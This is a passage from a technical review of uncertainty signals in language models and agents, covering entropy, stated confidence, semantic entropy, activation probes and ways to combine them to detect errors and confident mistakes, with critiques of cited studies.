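The model and the questions were the same throughout. The results are differences between groups in a plot, not AUROCs, so they show the direction of the relationship but not how well entropy would identify individual failures. The entropy covers only the most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one.

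Without a harness and in OpenCode, many of the wrong runs were both long and low in entropy. One possible reason is that the model kept repeating itself without making progress. Repeated text is easy to predict from what came before, so it lowers the average entropy. Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs.

Even within OpenCode, the relationship varied with the number of tool calls. In wrong runs, average entropy rose with the number of calls and peaked at about four. Among runs with six or more calls, the right ones had higher entropy. In separate tests on mathematics and science questions, Zhou and colleagues found that entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the final answer was right. A drop at that point may show only that the agent has new text to work from.

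### Confidence in an action and in the outcome

An agent can also be sure that a search is the right next move and still doubt that the search will find the answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of confidence and measure something close to both by asking the agent, at every step, how confident it is in its current action and how likely it is to complete the task. The agent writes these numbers itself, so they are not token probabilities.

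The longest runs were in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to do a chore. A built-in planner calculates the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance. The table gives average confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current action, early | −22.5 | −10.7 |
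| Current action, late | −31.1 | −13.3 |
| Whole task, early | −11.7 | +30.1 |
| Whole task, late | +42.0 | +83.2 |

Late in the runs, both agents' confidence was too low for their actions and far too high for the outcome. Correcting one confidence score by the error found in the other would therefore make it worse. The result for actions depends on a lenient definition of a correct action, which includes a step that achieves nothing as long as it doesn't move the agent further from the goal. Under a stricter definition, the same confidence could be too high.

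Lin and colleagues compare this with a result from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, but that experiment compared kinds of tools, not kinds of decisions. It measured the confidence that a small Qwen model stated on questions it got wrong in every set-up. Training the model to use web search raised this confidence from 0.879 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions. Training it to run code lowered the confidence from 0.971 to 0.890 on a set of mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, because search results are noisy and running code gives definite feedback. The tasks also differed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the tasks.

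Multiplying an agent's confidence over its steps doesn't reliably estimate its chance of success. Small errors in confidence compound across steps. If an agent is 90 percent confident at each of four independent steps but right 80 percent of the time, the product is 0.66, while the true chance of getting all four right is 0.41. Even accurate step probabilities can give a wrong estimate when multiplied, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. In the Qwen runs, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.49, but the chance of completing them without a mistake was 0.62.

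The number of steps so far is a much simpler predictor, and it did well in ALFWorld because failing runs go on for longer. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the agents' own forecasts. But on questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in under three steps on average, the step count was no better than chance (0.495), and the stated forecast ranked the runs better.

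### Checks before reusing a score

These reversals mean that a good AUROC in one setting isn't enough to justify using the same score in another. The user needs finished runs from the new setting, with the intended model, harness and tools, and a marker checked against human judgement. Five checks follow:

1. Find out whether high entropy goes with failure or success. With 50 failed and 50 successful runs, a useless score will have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 19 samples out of 20, so a value in that range settles nothing. The runs should come from 100 different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task tend to resemble each other.
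2. Compare the score with length. For a finished answer, this means the number of tokens. For a running agent, it means the number of steps so far, since the total isn't yet available. The score should still separate failures from successes among runs of similar length.
3. Test the score at the moment of use. If the operator wants to stop bad runs after ten steps, the test should use only the first ten steps of each run, including runs that later recovered.
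4. Give each run equal weight. In one group of 75 wrong runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, tool use made up 61.0 percent of all steps, but every one of those tool steps came from a single long run. Averaging the runs' separate shares gave 1.3 percent. Pooling tokens across runs can distort average entropy in the same way.
5. Set the threshold again, even if the score points the same way as before. The highest possible entropy depends on how many tokens the interface returns, so an alarm set at 2 nats for a list of 20 tokens would never go off for a list of five.

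## Confident errors and what other signals add

A model can give a wrong answer with a high top probability, a large margin and low entropy. This is unsurprising if the model has learned something false, because the distribution reflects what it learned. Confident errors are more puzzling when the model can answer the question correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looked for such errors, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) repeated the search later that year with more natural prompts.

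### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Both studies used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask each question six times after three worked examples, once always taking the most probable token and five times sampling at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference answer exactly.
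2. Ask the known questions again with a different prompt and only one worked example.
3. Measure the certainty of each answer by the probability of its first token, by the probability margin at that token, or by semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers.
4. Set a threshold for each measure and count the wrong answers that are more certain than the threshold.

The first study used two prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a weak student called Bob takes a test on which half marks are enough to pass. Answering like Bob could be a reasonable response to the second prompt, so the follow-up added instructions to be truthful, a range of personas, and 56 realistic prompts, which human raters judged neutral.

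With the realistic prompts, the models still incorrectly answered 4 to 5 percent of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7 to 11 percent of those in Natural Questions. Even an instruction to be accurate could trigger an error. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

To separate certain from uncertain answers, both studies chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes, counting errors above it and right answers below it:

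$$T^{\ast} = \arg\min_t \big(\#\{\text{errors above } t\} + \#\{\text{right answers below } t\}\big)$$

They used equal numbers of errors and right answers. Right answers naturally far outnumber errors, and using those natural proportions lowers the threshold, so more errors count as certain.

In the first study, 10 to 40 percent of the errors on known questions were above the threshold. In the follow-up the range was 9 to 43 percent, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These are the follow-up's figures for Mistral:

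| Share of errors that were highly certain | Probability | Margin | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Base model, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | 22.4% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

The percentages exclude errors on questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. Highly certain errors are a much smaller share of all known questions. By the probability measure, they made up roughly 1 percent of the base model's known TriviaQA questions and 4 percent of its known Natural Questions.

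### Could the test create the effect?

This threshold rule will usually leave some errors on the certain side unless a measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly. Suppose certainty follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones. The best threshold is then halfway between their peaks, and the share of errors above it determines the AUROC. A share of 9 percent corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97, 20 percent to 0.88 and 43 percent to 0.60. The headline range is therefore mostly another measure of how well certainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

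Even a perfectly calibrated model can make a large share of its errors with high confidence. If it answers 900 known questions with a confidence of 0.97 and 100 with a confidence of 0.60, it gets 27 of the first group and 40 of the second wrong, so 40 percent of its errors have a confidence of 0.97.

Results that don't depend on the threshold are stronger evidence. In the first study, the instruction-tuned Mistral gave 16,512 right answers and 1,338 wrong ones on TriviaQA. About 20 percent of the wrong answers, or about 270, had a probability of 0.9 or more. Right answers were more certain overall, so at least 20 percent of them, or 3,300, must also have had a probability that high. At most 7.5 percent of all answers at 0.9 or more were therefore wrong. That error rate would be acceptable if the model's confidence in these answers averaged 0.9, but far too high if it averaged 0.99.

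An answer described as "certain" can also have a first-token probability below 0.5. In the first study's examples of certain errors by base models, the probabilities were 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. The semantic entropy was zero in the first example, so its low probability may reflect several wordings of one answer.

The knowledge test also has a weakness, because sampling at temperature 0.5 sharpens the distribution. If a model gives the right one-token answer 67 percent of the time at temperature 1 and a single wrong answer otherwise, it is right 80 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and gets all five samples right about a third of the time. But fewer than 6 percent of the questions in the follow-up produced a mixture of right and wrong replies, so there can't have been many borderline cases. Those cases would also tend to produce uncertain errors.

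Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge test by steering the models' activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown ones. The gap suggests that the test detects a real difference between the two kinds of question, although most errors of both kinds remained.

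Marking mistakes are a more serious concern. Exact matching counts a right answer in different words as an error, and the model may well be confident in that answer. In the follow-up, a manual check of 40 errors found one that was essentially correct. Even at about that rate, if 20 of every 100 errors are highly certain, and two or three of the 100 are right answers given with confidence, those answers make up 10 to 15% of the highly certain group.

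The first study removed 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors to avoid this problem, yet two of the six errors it published as examples still look like correct answers. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she played in the 2018 series, but the reference answer was an actress from the original.

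Simhi and colleagues argue that highly certain errors aren't noise, because the same ones recur under different prompts. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, 28 percent of the questions with a highly certain error under either of two prompts had one under both. The overlap was 5 percent for random sets of errors of the same size, but 23 percent for the least certain errors, so most of the recurrence isn't specific to confident errors. The difference was larger in the instruction-tuned version, where the overlap was 36 percent for highly certain errors and 14 percent for the least certain.

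The studies show that a model can be confidently wrong about something it can get right. For example, when asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the instruction-tuned Llama gave "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.98. The studies don't show that this is a separate kind of error. Changing the prompt can move a margin by several logits. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and a new prompt shifts the margin by 6 toward the wrong answer, the wrong answer then leads by 3, and the model's confidence is 0.95 under both prompts. Asking the question in several ways can reveal some of these cases. In the first study, between a third and a half of the errors under one prompt disappeared under the other.

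### Refusals and citations

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested entropy on 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to make models invent something, such as the symptoms of a fictional disease. A refusal counted as the right response to the second half. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, average entropy per token separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.757. Response length alone reached 0.63.

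On citations the relationship reversed, and entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones. Mason and Anand's explanation is that an invented reference only has to follow a familiar pattern, such as a common surname, "et al." and a recent year, while a real one requires specific details that the model may be unsure of. The reversal may not occur in every model, because a model could also draw an invented surname from a flat, high-entropy distribution over many common names.

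Refusals also have low entropy. A model trained to say "I don't know" may begin that phrase with a probability of 0.98, after which the remaining words are almost certain. Its entropy is then as low as when it names the capital of France, because entropy measures how predictable the next token is. Low entropy can therefore reflect near-certainty about refusing rather than confidence about the subject of the question.

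Mason and Anand conclude that entropy will become less useful as models learn to refuse honestly, but that depends on what entropy is used to predict. If it is used to find bad responses, honest refusals and correct facts should both have low entropy, and the problem is refusals of questions the model could have answered. If it is used to tell whether the model knows the answer, low entropy is ambiguous, because it can accompany either a correct answer or an honest refusal. Separating refusals from answers and then setting a threshold for each group removes much of the confusion.

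They also argue, too strongly, that a model can't change its entropy under standard training without affecting whether it is right. Entropy neurons can change the entropy without changing the top-ranked token.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy compares whole answers. The researcher samples several answers, usually five to twenty, and a second model judges which of them have the same meaning. With $P_c$ as the share of probability on meaning $c$,

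$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c P_c \log P_c$$

Published versions of the formula differ. The one printed in both of Simhi and colleagues' studies averages $-\log P_c$ over the groups without weighting them by share. For two groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted formula gives 0.33 nats and the unweighted one gives 1.20. Both give 0.69 for an even split, so the unweighted formula gives a higher uncertainty for the lopsided split than for the even one.

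Semantic entropy works well when wording varies but meaning doesn't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Qwen model's answers to an opinion question, which all took the same position although the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings. On a mathematics question, however, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low.

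More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time, ten samples all agree 35 percent of the time. If it gives that answer 98 percent of the time, they all agree 82 percent of the time. In the Mistral figures above, semantic entropy left fewer confident errors than token probability did for the base model, but not for the instruction-tuned model.

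### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, which works even with models whose probabilities aren't available. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models' stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability of the chosen option on eight classification tasks. The probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 over the permitted options.

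Within a task, the correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. The correlation between averages for each combination of model, task and prompt was 0.48, mostly because instruction-tuned models tended to have higher values of both kinds than base models. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

The relationship is weak partly because the stated scores often cluster around a few high values. The calibration error of stated confidence was also larger for instruction-tuned models (0.287) than for base models (0.191).

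Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, rather than with the probability of a chosen option, on two tasks with free-form answers. The relationship was usually stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and stronger on TriviaQA than on questions about a passage of text.

Starting the prompt with criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks raised the model's stated confidence and weakened the relationship between stated confidence and token probability. Asking the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

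A weak correlation between two signals doesn't show which one better predicts correctness, and the evidence on stated confidence varies widely. In Mason and Anand's study, which used questions designed to provoke fabrication, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 because the models were more confident when they made things up than when they stated facts. In Li and colleagues' study of search agents, stated confidence at the last step beat every token-based score. Stated confidence therefore needs testing on the intended task, including whether higher confidence goes with correct or incorrect answers.

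### What activations can add

A probe predicts correctness, or some other property, from the model's activations. In principle it has at least as much information as any score based on the probabilities, because the model computes them from the final activation vector $h$. For any score $U$ of the distribution $p$,

$$U(p) = U\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))\big)$$

A sufficiently flexible probe on $h$ could therefore reproduce the score. The score can't reproduce everything a probe could read from $h$, because normalisation discards the vector's length and softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The probe's ability to reproduce the score is guaranteed for the vector that produces the distribution, but not for a single vector from a middle layer, because later layers can bring in information from other positions.

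The full distribution usually determines the normalised vector, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has dimensions. Entropy, margin and top-one probability discard much more information, since each reduces the distribution to one number.

More information doesn't guarantee better predictions. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights to estimate, whereas temperature scaling has one parameter. With few labelled examples, the probe may fit accidental features of its training data.

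Liang and colleagues tested how much usable information each stage adds. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, starting with the meanings of the model's answer and 20 samples. They then added token probabilities, activations and finally the separate updates that each part of the network writes to the residual stream. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Information available | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B base, MMLU |
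|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.796 |
| And token probabilities | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.800 |
| And activations | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| And separate updates | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the largest gain from activations was 0.036. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, adding activations to the base model's classifier slightly lowered the AUROC, even though the classifier had more information. The comparison may understate what activations can do alone, because every classifier already had the 20 samples.

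Activations helped most on confident errors, where the other signals are least useful. In one test, Liang and colleagues isolated the part of the activation vector that has little effect on the token probabilities. This part predicted correctness by itself, but adding it to the rest of the vector barely improved the prediction, so it doesn't seem to contain separate information about the model's errors.

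Simhi and colleagues also found that probes caught more of the errors a model made with high certainty than certainty-based methods did. That comparison favours probes by design, because it selects errors that certainty has already failed to flag. Probes trained on a dataset that wasn't built for the specific model did worse, which suggests that each model needs its own labels.

### A probe that detects errors but not their consequences

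A much larger advantage for probes appears in Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. They trained a probe to tell these conversations from clean ones, and compared it with six token-based scores: maximum, average and early entropy, lowest top-one probability, average margin and average log-probability. These are the AUROCs:

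| Model | Probe: is there a planted error? | Best token-based score | Same probe: will the error spoil the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe also detected kinds of error that were missing from its training data, with AUROCs of at least 0.916. But all the tests used the same kind of arithmetic problem, so they don't show that the probe would work on other tasks.

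Some of the signal may be in the text itself. A probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer reached about 0.91, although the model has done no computation at that point and the vectors only identify the tokens. A probe can detect an answer in the wrong unit or ten times too large from the text, even if the model has not internally recognized the error. The token-based scores may also have had a technical problem, since maximum entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in several tests, which is the value a constant score would give.

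The last column tests the probe on a different question from the one it was trained on. Every conversation in that test contains a planted error, so the presence of an error can't separate the conversations that end in a wrong answer from those that don't. A probe trained on final correctness might do better. The samples were also small. The published accuracies correspond to 86 problems per condition, and each model solved at most 27 of them without the planted error. In a sample of that size, an AUROC near 0.5 rules out strong prediction but not weak.

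### Combining signals

The simplest way to combine signals is to fit a logistic regression on labelled cases, with a weight $w_i$ for each signal $s_i$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots$$

The fitted weights account for overlap between signals. Entropy and margin come from the same distribution, so warnings from both are not independent evidence. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong and each of two warnings is three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. An answer with both warnings has a 50 percent chance of being wrong if the warnings are independent among wrong answers and among right ones, but only a 25 percent chance if the second warning just repeats the first.

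Different signals can also handle different kinds of question. Mason and Anand used entropy to choose which answers to review, but for citations they checked whether the source existed. These are the resulting accuracies, starting from 75.8 percent with no review:

| Share of answers reviewed | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, with lookup for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
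| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

If reviewers correct every error they see, reviewing a random 30 percent of answers would give about 83 percent accuracy. Adding the lookup improved the result by 1.6 points when 30 percent of answers could be reviewed, but slightly lowered it when only 10 percent could be.

Stated confidence can also help when combined with voting. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. Majority voting was right 73.1 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3 percent. The unweighted votes came from prompts that didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain could come from the change of prompt.

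When signals disagree, the pattern suggests what to check:

| Disagreement | Possible reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High token entropy, low semantic entropy | Several wordings of one answer | Judge confidence by meaning |
| High probability of the final answer token, but different answers across runs | The written reasoning goes different ways | Use the share of runs that agree |
| High stated confidence, low token probability | The stated score doesn't reflect the distribution | Sample more answers or refer the case |
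| Confident answer, but the probe predicts an error | A confident error, or a case unlike the probe's training data | Check an outside source or refer the case |

Disagreement among samples usually raises the chance of an error without making one likely. When errors are rare, most disagreements can be false alarms, as can most entropy peaks in a chain of reasoning. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, because a model that has learned a falsehood may produce it confidently every time.

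Acting on a flagged error can also make a correct answer wrong. Goel and colleagues' probe flagged an error in 65 of Qwen2.5 3B's conversations. Regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 final answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Generating four continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to contain an error corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong. Telling the model to recheck its work changed none of the outcomes.
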